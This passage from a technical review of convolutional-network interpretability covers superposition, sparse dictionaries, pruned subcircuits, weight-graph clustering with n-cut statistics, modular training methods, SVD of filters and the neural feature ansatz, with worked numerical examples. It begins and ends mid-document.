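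They attribute such channels to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several channels that also serve other features. In the car circuit, one layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer has none and spreads the information about cars over several channels that mostly respond to dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixture can't be due to a failure to tell them apart.

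Superposition saves channels. A layer with n channels has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. To see how this works and what it does to the weights, consider a layer with four channels and five features. Each of four dog features sets one channel to 1. The fifth feature, cars, sets all four channels to 0.5. A car detector in the next layer has a weight of 0.5 on each channel and a bias of −0.5:

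- For a car, it gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- For one dog feature, it gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
- For two dog features at once, it gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for a car.

The car detector works as long as the features rarely occur together. But someone who has named the four channels after dog features would see four positive weights from dogs to the car detector and conclude that dogs make the network more likely to detect a car. A detector for the first dog feature could have a weight of 1 on the first channel and −1/3 on each of the other three. It outputs 1 for its own feature and 0 for a car. Its negative weights appear to be there to suppress the other dog features, but they also cancel the response to cars.

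#### Sparse dictionaries

One response to superposition is to give up channels as the units and look for better directions. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations of all channels at one position, written as a list x, with a dictionary of learned directions d. In a common form, training makes this cost small:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_m f_m\,d_m\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_m |f_m|$$

The coefficients f measure how strongly each direction is present, and the second term keeps most of them at 0. Olshausen and Field used almost the same loss function for image patches in 1996. Here it applies to channel activations, and the dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has channels.

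Once the directions are known, the weights can be read again. The kernel from a direction d to output channel j is

$$K_{j\leftarrow d}(u)=\sum_i K_{ji}(u)\,d_i$$

In the example, the car direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its weight to the car detector is 1 and its weight to the first dog detector is 0. But the weight from the first dog direction to the car detector is still 0.5, and only the bias stops a single dog feature from activating that detector. Better directions therefore remove some of the false connections, but not those caused by overlap between the directions.

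In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. The autoencoders split some polysemantic channels into features that were easier to interpret. They also revealed additional curve detectors for orientations in the gaps between the ten known channels. Those ten had looked like a complete family, so even the network's best-studied circuit included curve detectors that no single channel represented.

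Dictionary directions may not be the natural units either. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder uses a separate direction for each narrow range of curve orientations, although orientation varies continuously. Its method groups directions into blocks, and a single block covers all orientations. Within the block, the study found patterns that repeat once, twice or three times as a curve turns through a full circle. A pattern that repeats twice is the same for opposite orientations. According to the study, this explains why Olah and colleagues found families of curve-related channels that repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360.

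Dictionaries come from activations, so a reading based on them no longer relies on the weights alone. The ReLUs also still act on channels, not on the dictionary's directions, which limits how far one can multiply the weights from layer to layer.

#### Pruning to isolate a circuit

Another approach keeps the channels and identifies which weights a channel needs to respond to one of the things it detects. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes connections from a network while preserving a chosen channel's responses to a chosen set of images. The remaining connections form a subcircuit. For a channel that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, one can extract a subcircuit for each and measure how many connections the two share.

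Two subcircuits might differ only because pruning gives slightly different results for any two sets of images. As a control, the study mixed the dog and metal patches, split them at random into two halves, and extracted a subcircuit for each half. These two subcircuits could not be separated and shared most of their connections, which makes it much more plausible that the channel's responses to dogs and to metal depend on different weights.

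The same study examined a channel that responds to circles. Arcs from different parts of the circle needed different weights, but arcs of different sizes with the same rotation shared a subcircuit. The need for different weights agrees with the curve circuit in InceptionV1, where each orientation has its own detectors. The shared subcircuit would be hard to see in a picture of the kernels. Corners can partly activate an arc detector when their sides run in the same direction as the ends of the arc, which complicates the result somewhat.

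A subcircuit chosen using one set of images can lack weights that matter on others. For example, if a weight stops the terrier response when the image shows grass, but no patch in the chosen set contains grass, pruning can remove the weight without any visible effect. Similar doubts arise for circuits that preserve whole categories in vision networks. Andrade (2025) found circuits with an average sparsity of 45.3% that kept 90.9% of the original accuracy on new images. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the overlap between the circuits for two categories ranged from under 1% to over 99%, and suggests that the full network needs inhibition to keep competing pathways apart. If so, a circuit that works alone may leave out much of what the network does with many categories at once.

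### Automated readings of weights

All these case studies took a lot of manual work, and two studies from 2026 examine whether language models could do part of it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied text networks trained so that most weights are exactly 0. They set one of the remaining weights to 0, recorded where the predictions changed, and asked a language model for a short rule describing those places. One rule picked out the words "import" and "from" in program code.

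To pass, a rule had to cover no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. On text that the language model had not seen, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse networks had rules that passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. All four networks were transformers for text, so the result doesn't establish that single weights in convolutional networks are interpretable. The low figures for ordinary networks also give some reason to doubt that they are.

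In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) followed up a report by Takehi and colleagues that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could tell from a small network's weights which game the network played. Ahmed gave another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, all the weights of small convolutional image classifiers as text. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights, and Claude could neither run the classifiers nor use a calculator.

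The model handled some calculations well. Batch normalisation keeps a running estimate of each channel's variance, which starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at every update. In one classifier, these estimates were near 0.9³ = 0.729, and the model correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three updates. In classifiers for CIFAR-10, it found that the output weights separate the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes, and it named the dataset with 90% and 92% confidence.

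Ahmed then reordered the outputs of one classifier, which leaves its computation unchanged. The model found the vehicle group in its new position but still named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and its interpretations of all nine class pairs were wrong. It also described a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier for animal photographs. It labelled one output "frog" because a green feature favoured it, but the output stood for trees.

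Most of these tests ran only once, and the language model might do better if it could write code to follow the weights through the layers. By its own account, it read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the ones between. The connections between deeper features are in those middle layers, so the study doesn't establish that convolutional networks can be read automatically either.

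## Grouping channels by how strongly they connect

Tracing a network one connection at a time is slow. If the channels fall into groups with few strong connections between them, a researcher can study each group separately. Looking for such groups is a second way of clustering weights. It uses only how large a kernel's weights are and which channels the kernel joins, and ignores the kernel's shape.

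### From kernels to a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a convolutional network into a graph. Each channel is a node, and an edge joins two channels if a kernel links them. The edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the kernel, so the edge detector from the first section, with three rows of (−1, 0, 1), gives a weight of 6. The graph leaves out the input image and the fully connected layers at the end. If a layer uses batch normalisation, Filan and colleagues divide each channel's weights by the channel's running standard deviation and multiply them by its trained scale.

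The conversion discards the arrangement of the weights inside a kernel. It also discards their signs, so two channels that suppress each other look as closely linked as two that support each other. For example, the channels for left-facing and right-facing dog heads in InceptionV1 could end up in the same group even though they lower each other's responses.

A good split keeps most of the edge weight inside the groups. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how far a split into k groups falls short of this:

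$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

The degree of a channel is the total weight of its edges. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of the degrees in group X, and W is the total weight of the edges that leave the group. The score is 0 if the groups have no connections with each other and k if all the weight runs between groups. (Some papers halve it.)

Suppose four channels are connected in a row, with edge weights ab = 4, bc = 1 and cd = 4. Their degrees are 4, 5, 5 and 4. The split {a, b}, {c, d} cuts only the edge bc, and each group has a volume of 9, so the score is 1/9 + 1/9 ≈ 0.22. The split {a, c}, {b, d} cuts all three edges and scores 9/9 + 9/9 = 2, the worst possible result. Dividing by the volume keeps the measure from favouring tiny groups. Separating a channel with a single, very weak edge would cut the least weight, but all of that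 channel's weight would leave its group, adding 1 to the score.

Finding the best split exactly takes too long for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds an approximate answer. This method gives each channel k coordinates, chosen so that strongly connected channels get similar values, and then groups the channels with k-means. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues of the matrix

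$$L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}(D-A)$$

where A is the table of edge weights and D has the degrees on its diagonal. In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for all four channels and doesn't help to separate them. The second is (1, 0.8, −0.8, −1), which places a and b at one end and c and d at the other. Its eigenvalue is 0.2, close to the n-cut of 0.22. In general, low eigenvalues mean that a graph is easy to split.

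The n-cut also depends on the arbitrary scale of each channel. Suppose the four channels are in successive layers of a ReLU network. Halving the weight and bias that feed b, and doubling the weight from b to c, leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the edge weights to 2, 2 and 4. The n-cut of the same split then rises from 0.22 to 2/6 + 2/10 ≈ 0.53. The correction for batch normalisation doesn't remove this dependence, because one can still change a channel's trained scale and compensate in the next layer's weights.

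### Comparison with shuffled weights

Even random weights are easier to split in some places than in others, so a low n-cut is only informative when compared with a null model. Filan and colleagues shuffled the edge weights within each layer, which is equivalent to randomly choosing which channels each kernel connects, and split the shuffled network with the same algorithm. They repeated both steps 50 times, or 100 times for networks trained on ImageNet. If a trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled versions, the p-value is just under 0.02.

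The project began with *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which covered only fully connected networks. These had four hidden layers of 256 units, and 90% of their weights were pruned in a final stage of training. Each network was divided into four groups and compared with 320 shuffled versions of itself. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, scored lower than all their shuffled versions. The same was true of seven of the ten networks trained on MNIST digits, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10.

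The differences were small. On MNIST, the n-cut averaged 2.00 for the trained networks and 2.04 for the shuffled ones. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, which is 50% for the trained networks. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Both papers also report experiments with images of random noise and random labels. When trained on 60,000 such images, too many to memorise, the networks learned nothing and were no easier to split than their shuffled versions. When trained on 3,000 images without dropout, a method that switches off random units at each training step, the networks memorised the labels, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffled version. Noise contains no objects or parts for a group to specialise in, so a low n-cut doesn't show that the groups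 correspond to meaningful features.

The 2021 study used 12 groups and added convolutional networks. With 12 equal groups chosen at random, about 11/12 of the weight would leave its group, for an n-cut of about 11. Small networks with three layers of 64 channels scored between 10.90 and 10.95 before training. The table shows averages over five training runs for these networks and for a larger design, VGG:

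| Network and images | Training | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | No regularisation | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small, MNIST | Penalty on large weights | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small, MNIST | Penalty, then pruning | 10.75 | 9.76 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No regularisation | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and penalty | 8.36 | 8.25 | 1 of 5 |
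| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and penalty, then pruning | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |

These results are inconsistent. Pruning eliminated the effect in the small network but produced it in VGG. Without regularisation, VGG was much harder to split than its shuffled versions. This may be because large weights in a trained network are concentrated in a few channels. Shuffling would then scatter them and create isolated pairs of strongly linked channels, which are easy to separate from the rest. If so, a null model that preserves each channel's total weight would be a fairer comparison.

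The results for ImageNet networks are more consistent, although Filan and colleagues tested only one network of each type:

| Network | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling | Weight leaving its group | The same after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
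| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All six networks scored lower than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. But for some networks, the shuffled versions' scores hardly vary, so even a difference of half a percentage point passes the test. The low n-cuts of ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 come almost entirely from their architecture, since their shuffled versions score nearly as low. Filan and colleagues make the same point about Inception-V3, whose design already divides it into modules.

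The division into layers can also produce a low n-cut. When Filan and colleagues split fully connected networks into only two groups, the n-cut was about 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks. The best cut probably ran roughly between two layers, where shuffling makes no difference.

### Whether the groups correspond to features

One way to study what the groups do is to use a task with two separate parts. Filan and colleagues placed two MNIST digits side by side in one image and used the last digit of their sum as the label, so that 7 and 8 gave 5. A network can process the two halves independently before it combines them. All five fully connected networks trained on this task scored lower than all their shuffled versions. When both halves showed the same digit, which made the second half unnecessary, only two of five networks did so before pruning.

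In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made pictures of what the first-layer groups in such networks respond to. Almost every group depended mainly on one half of the image, much more than random groups of the same size did, so in this case the groups found from the weights reflected a real division of labour. For convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues put the two images in separate input channels instead, and the effect was much weaker. At most three of five networks scored lower than all their shuffled versions, and none did after pruning.

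#### Lesions and visualisations

Nobody knows the right groups for a network trained on ordinary photographs, so Hod and colleagues tested two properties that useful groups should have. They split each group by layer and compared each part with 19 random sets of the same number of channels from the same layer, to control for size and depth.

In one test, called a lesion, Hod and colleagues set all the weights into and out of a group to 0 and measured how much accuracy dropped. In the other, they used feature visualisation to find an image that activated the whole group as strongly as possible. If the channels detect related patterns, a single image should be able to activate them all strongly.

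They summarised each test in two ways. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p, where p is a group's rank among the random sets, with low ranks for groups that do best on the test. It is about 0.98 by chance and higher if unusually many groups do well. The effect measure shows how the average group compares with random sets:

$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

Here x is the group's result and μ is the average for the random sets. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means that the group's result is about 10% higher. These are the figures for groups found from the weights of the whole network:

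| Network | Lesion, Fisher | Lesion, effect | Visualisation, Fisher | Visualisation, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |

In VGG-16, removing a group typically did about one and a half times as much damage as removing a random set of channels. In the other three networks, some groups were unusually important, but the average group mattered less than a random set. Researchers can therefore use the method to find parts of a network worth studying further, as Hod and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show what those parts do.

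The groups also did not correspond to classes. If a group were specific to dogs, removing it should harm recognition of dogs much more than recognition of trucks. In VGG-16, removing a group spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random set of channels did. The images that activated a group most strongly also did not make the network unusually confident in one class. The channels in a group may respond to visual features that many classes share, but labeling the groups "dogs" or "vehicles" would be wrong.

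Hod and colleagues repeated the tests with groups based on correlations between activations and found no clear overall advantage over groups based on weights. This is encouraging for weight-based methods. An exception was the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, where activation-based groups responded to their best image about twice as strongly as random sets did, while weight-based groups responded no more strongly than random sets.

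Near-identical channels could also explain some of the results, because copies of one channel all respond to the same image. Hod and colleagues argue against this because copies should be easier to detect from activations than from weights, yet activation-based groups were not reliably better. The exception on CIFAR-10 weakens that argument. The method also assigns each channel to only one group, which doesn't suit polysemantic channels.

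*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a later summary of this research, describes image networks as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The ImageNet figures above are better evidence that these networks are often clusterable than that they are highly clusterable.

#### Similar inputs or similar effects

Channels can be grouped by what activates them or by how they affect the output. Grouping by effect would pair a channel for fur with one for floppy ears, because both may make the answer "dog" more likely even though they respond to different patterns. Two channels for the same kind of stripe would be put together when grouping by input, even if one supports "zebra" and the other "barcode".

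Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measured how much this choice matters in 249 small, fully connected networks trained on MNIST. They compared units by their inputs, using the covariance of their activations and their sensitivity to the same pixels, and by their effects on the network's outputs and error. The input-based measures produced groups similar to each other, as did the effect-based measures. But the input-based groups had little in common with the effect-based ones, and training made them only slightly more alike.

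This makes the groups in a weight graph harder to interpret, because a channel's edges include both its incoming and outgoing kernels. Two channels can land in the same group because they take input from the same channels, send output to the same channels, or both. Lange and colleagues used activations and gradients, so how the disagreement affects weight graphs of convolutional networks remains untested.

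Lange and colleagues also found that dropout made units easier to group, although they had expected the opposite. The units became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another when it was switched off. Copying may also explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in Filan and colleagues' fully connected networks, in which case the lower n-cut has little to do with dividing a task into parts.

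### Training for separable groups

If ordinary training doesn't produce clearly separate groups, a designer can try to create them. Splitting AlexNet across two processors did this by accident, separating most colour filters from the others. *Branch Specialization*, another article in the Circuits thread, suggests a feedback loop as the cause. Once the early part of a branch has slightly more of the inputs that a certain feature needs, the later part tends to learn that feature, and the early part then tends to develop more of those inputs.

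Filan and colleagues tried to produce groups without changing the architecture. They added a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the weight graph, which are low when the graph is easy to split. Because calculating eigenvalues takes a lot of computation, they tested this only with a small, fully connected network and MNIST images reduced to 7×7 pixels. After pruning, the average n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, accuracy did not fall, but only one of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions.

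Filan and colleagues also changed the starting weights. They gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6, and multiplied those between units with the same tag by 4.6. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST and then pruned, this lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75 with no loss of accuracy. It was much less effective in convolutional networks, where no pruned network had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions. The factors for these networks were closer to 1 (0.8 and 2.8), which may partly explain this.

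Another approach gives each unit a position in space and penalises long connections. Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as brain-inspired modular training. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, lists its use in large models as an open question. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to make decisions by trial and error, and adds ways to find the modules and work out what they do. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that certain kinds of noise during training, or equivalent penalties, also produce modular connections if the problem has separate parts. When trained on little data, the resulting networks performed much better on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary fully connected ones.

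#### Rewarding weights inside fixed groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, use a simpler measure than the n-cut. For a layer with weights W, the clusterability C is the share of the squared weight that stays inside the groups:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

Spectral clustering divided a normally trained CIFAR-10 network into two groups with a C of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random grouping. Training probably explains only part of this difference, because the algorithm would find groups with C above 0.5 even in random weights.

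Golechha and colleagues then divided the units into equal blocks before training and rewarded a high C as well as correct answers. The weights therefore adapt to the groups, which is the reverse of the usual order. They tested a network with four groups by leaving only one group on, then by switching off one group at a time. One group could recognise trucks by itself, and the network could no longer do so reliably without it. They also removed the connections that were unnecessary for recognising a given class. The remaining circuits were smaller than in an ordinary network, which should make them easier to study.

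However, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) reports that training for clusterability lowers accuracy and doesn't reliably make groups more specialised than those in ordinary networks. A group can have almost no connection to the others and still help the network recognise every class. The truck result shows that specialised groups can appear, but not that separating the weights is enough to produce them.

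#### Making groups compete

Rossigneux and Haroun leave the weights unconstrained and make groups of units compete for each image instead. They add up the squared activations in each group, take the square root, and keep only the group with the largest result. All the other groups in that layer output 0. To train this choice, they convert the group totals into probabilities q with a softmax and minimise

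$$L_{\text{route}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H\big(q(x_i)\big)-H(\bar q)$$

where B is the number of images in a batch, q̄ is the average of their probabilities, and H is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal. The first term rewards a clear choice for each image, and the second rewards using all the groups.

For example, suppose there are two groups. If half of the images give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), the loss is 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.368. If every image gives (0.9, 0.1), the choices are equally clear, but the loss is 0.325 − 0.325 = 0. Without the second term, training could send every image to the same group and leave the rest unused.

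On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance, although this part of the loss doesn't use labels. When all the groups stayed active during training, they still specialised but didn't work well alone. Specialisation therefore doesn't guarantee that a group can be studied in isolation.

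The method improves interpretability mainly because the choice of group shows which kinds of image each group handles. Seeing this requires running the network, because the method doesn't make the weights themselves easier to read. It also leaves the convolutional channels unchanged, since the groups are in the fully connected layers at the end.

*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) describes a training method that applies to convolutional channels. The method rewards the network for activating similar sets of channels on images of the same class and different sets on images of different classes, and it pushes weak activations towards zero. Because these rewards use the class labels directly, the training imposes the link between groups and classes that Hod and colleagues did not find in ordinary networks.

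## What matrix decomposition and theory say about trained filters

A matrix decomposition analyzes all the filters in a layer together to find the patterns in a patch to which the whole layer responds most strongly, whereas tracing connections and grouping channels both start from single channels. Several theories of training also make predictions about this joint structure, but few about individual filters.

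### A layer as a matrix

A convolutional layer can be written as a matrix W in which each row holds all the weights of one filter. For a layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3×3 kernels, W has 128 rows and 576 columns. If x is an input patch flattened in the same order as the weights, Wx lists the responses of all 128 filters to that patch before bias and ReLU.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

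$$W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Each v is a patch direction, which is a pattern of length one in the patch, and the v's are perpendicular to each other. Each u is a pattern of length one across the output channels. The singular value s is the strength of the link between v and u, so a patch equal to v produces the output u multiplied by s. By convention, the list starts with the largest singular value.

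Take a layer with one input channel, patches of three pixels in a row, and two filters:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&-3\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first filter responds to patches that are brighter on the left, and the second responds to overall brightness. Because the rows are perpendicular, the patch directions are the filters scaled to length one. They are (0.71, 0, −0.71), with a singular value of √18 ≈ 4.24, and (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), with a singular value of √3 ≈ 1.73. The layer does not respond to the one remaining direction, (0.41, −0.82, 0.41). When the rows are not perpendicular, the patch directions are mixtures of the filters.

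Real patches are longer in some directions than in others, but the ranking assumes equal length in every direction. For example, the patch (11, 10, 9) is a faint slope on a bright background. The first filter gives 6 and the second gives 30, so the direction with the smaller singular value contributes five times as much.

The ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of each filter. Multiplying the second filter by ten raises the singular value for brightness from 1.73 to 17.3 and moves brightness to the top of the list, even though the next layer can undo the change. A large singular value therefore indicates importance only if something such as a penalty on large weights during training has fixed the scales.

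### A framework for reading the directions

In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) used this decomposition to interpret image classifiers. They first had to justify choosing the patch matrix, because a convolution can also be written as a much larger matrix that acts on the whole image. For the second layer of VGG-16, the larger matrix has about 3.2 million singular values, compared with 64 for the patch matrix.

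To choose between the two matrices, they used a measure by Martin and Mahoney that predicts a network's test accuracy from the distribution of its singular values, without test images. In three families of ImageNet classifiers, the patch matrix gave considerably better predictions than the large one. This is a reasonable argument for the patch matrix, but it doesn't test whether a singular vector corresponds to a feature that anyone could name.

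To interpret the directions, Praggastis and colleagues ran images through the network. They multiplied each patch's match with a direction v by the singular value s and averaged the results over the image. They counted a direction as significant for a class if this average passed a threshold in most of the class's images, usually 75%. They then linked each direction to the classes where it was significant, and used feature visualisations and sample images to work out what each direction detected.

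In the second layer of a small MNIST network, ten directions were significant for at least one digit. One responded to large black areas, most strongly where the black lay just to the left of a white stroke. Another responded more strongly to patches with more white and narrow black edges. In the seventh convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the visualisations linked to living things had softer edges than those linked to vehicles.

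These readings are only illustrations, because Praggastis and colleagues did not remove a direction from a network and check whether it got worse at recognizing the expected classes. They acknowledge that averaging over an image discards information about where the signal was. Another weakness is that the method counts only positive signals, even though the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary (flipping the signs of u and v together leaves W unchanged). A direction could therefore pass the threshold with one sign and fail with the other.

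### Filters and gradients

A theory of training could explain why a layer favours certain patch directions. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, proposed what they call the convolutional neural feature ansatz. (An ansatz is an assumed form that researchers adopt because it seems to fit.) It holds that after training

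$$W^{\mathsf T}W\;\propto\;\sum_{\text{images}}\ \sum_{\text{patches }x}\nabla_x f\,(\nabla_x f)^{\mathsf T}$$

The left side is a matrix with one entry for each pair of positions in a filter. Each entry is the product of a filter's weights at those two positions, summed over all filters. Dividing an entry by the number of filters gives the covariance between the weights at the two positions, but without subtracting the means. The matrix's eigenvectors are the patch directions v, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

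On the right side, f is the network's output and ∇f is its gradient, which lists, for each number in the patch, how much the output would change if that number rose slightly. The gradient covers changes in one patch at a time, although a pixel usually belongs to several overlapping patches. The outer product of the gradient with itself is a table of all pairwise products of its entries. The sum of these tables is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, up to a constant factor.

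Under the ansatz, therefore, a layer's filters favour the directions in which changing the patch would change the output most. If this is right, we can learn about the network's sensitivity from WᵀW without running the network on many images.

Some of the agreement is built in, though. A patch affects the output only through Wx, so the chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀδ, where δ lists how much the output depends on each of the layer's responses. The AGOP is then

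$$W^{\mathsf T}\,\overline{\delta\delta^{\mathsf T}}\,W$$

where the bar stands for the average. If the later layers depended equally on every channel, in ways unrelated from one channel to the next, the middle term would be a multiple of the identity matrix. The ansatz would then hold for any filters at all, trained or not. What needs explaining is why the agreement is better in trained networks.

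#### How well it fits

Beaglehole and colleagues calculated both tables for AlexNet and all the VGG and ResNet classifiers in PyTorch's collection of networks trained on ImageNet. In the ResNets, they tested only the first convolution of each block. The Pearson correlation between the entries of the two tables was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-13, and in most other cases.

As a control, they measured the correlation between filters and gradients in randomly initialised ResNets. It was lower than in trained ones, so training does strengthen it. As a second control, they compared WᵀW before and after training, which confirmed that the filters had changed a lot.

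The correlations were also consistently high in SimpleNet, a plainer network trained on five sets of small images. In experiments with shallow networks on ten datasets, larger patches slightly reduced the agreement, and max-pooling gave better agreement than average pooling or no pooling.

A high Pearson correlation is a rather forgiving test. In the example above,

$$W^{\mathsf T}W=\begin{pmatrix}10&1&-8\\1&1&1\\-8&1&10\end{pmatrix}$$

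The square root of this matrix has the same eigenvectors, but its eigenvalues are 4.24 and 1.73 instead of 18 and 3. The entries of the two matrices still have a correlation of exactly 1, because the brightness direction adds the same number to all nine entries, and Pearson correlation ignores a constant added to every entry. A perfect correlation is peculiar to this example, but it shows that two matrices can correlate almost perfectly and still differ in how much one direction matters relative to another.

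#### Edge detectors without a network

If gradients determine which features a layer learns, they should also allow feature learning outside neural networks. Beaglehole and colleagues tested this with kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images. ("Kernel" here means the formula that measures similarity.) An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed formula and doesn't learn features.

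They fitted a kernel machine that compares images patch by patch, calculated its AGOP, and used the result to stretch the patches along the directions that mattered most. Then they fitted the machine again and repeated the process. After training on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the leading eigenvectors of the AGOP looked like edge detectors. They also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. A deeper version of the method learns several layers of features in turn. The table gives test accuracy:

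| Images | Fixed similarity | One learned layer | Several learned layers | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.38% | 85.02% | 87.28% | 84.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.74% | 67.97% | 67.97% | 64.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.64% | 37.64% | 37.64% | 29.78% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 91.76% | 93.02% | 93.02% | 93.35% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 86.01% | 86.73% | 87.60% | 88.35% |

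Learned features raised accuracy by almost six points on house numbers but made little or no difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The method helps most where the object stands out from an irrelevant background. Further tests on digits and bars hidden in noise are consistent with this.

Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that the AGOP is the mathematical origin of edge detectors in convolutional networks. The kernel machine shows that gradients are enough to produce these detectors. But Olshausen and Field obtained similar filters in 1996 without labels or a classifier, so gradients of a classifier's output can't be the only way to get them.

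### Proofs and counterexamples

Beaglehole and colleagues prove the ansatz for a single step of training that starts from filters of all zeros. This case is far simpler than a trained network with hundreds of different filters, because after one step every filter is a multiple of the same weighted sum of training patches. Every gradient must then point along that sum, so the two sides of the ansatz must be proportional. The proof also assumes that the activation function has a non-zero slope at 0, which is true of tanh but not of ReLU, whose slope there is not well defined.

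For fully connected networks, *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) had introduced the idea and proved it in several settings, though some of the proofs assume that certain weights and gradients are independent. These results concern gradients with respect to the whole input instead of patches.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a sharper result for linear networks, which have no activation functions. With L layers, the first layer's WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. The reason is easy to see if the layers start out balanced, so that each scales a given direction by the same factor s. Three such layers together scale it by s³. The AGOP contains the square of this, s⁶, and the first layer's WᵀW contains s², which is the cube root of s⁶.

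The convolutional ansatz uses a power of 1, while *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses ½ for networks with one hidden layer. We can't tell from the correlations above which power is right, as the square-root example shows.

Tansley and colleagues prove that the relation still emerges during training if a linear network starts out unbalanced, provided that training penalises large weights. Some such condition is unavoidable. Rescaling a filter and compensating in the next layer changes WᵀW but not the gradients, so the ansatz can't hold for every set of weights that computes a given function. At best, it describes the sets of weights that training tends to reach, and a penalty favours those in which a filter's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large.

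Tansley and colleagues also construct networks with nonlinear activation functions for which the ansatz fails. These networks can fit their training data arbitrarily closely, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the ansatz holds.

#### Filters as sums of patches

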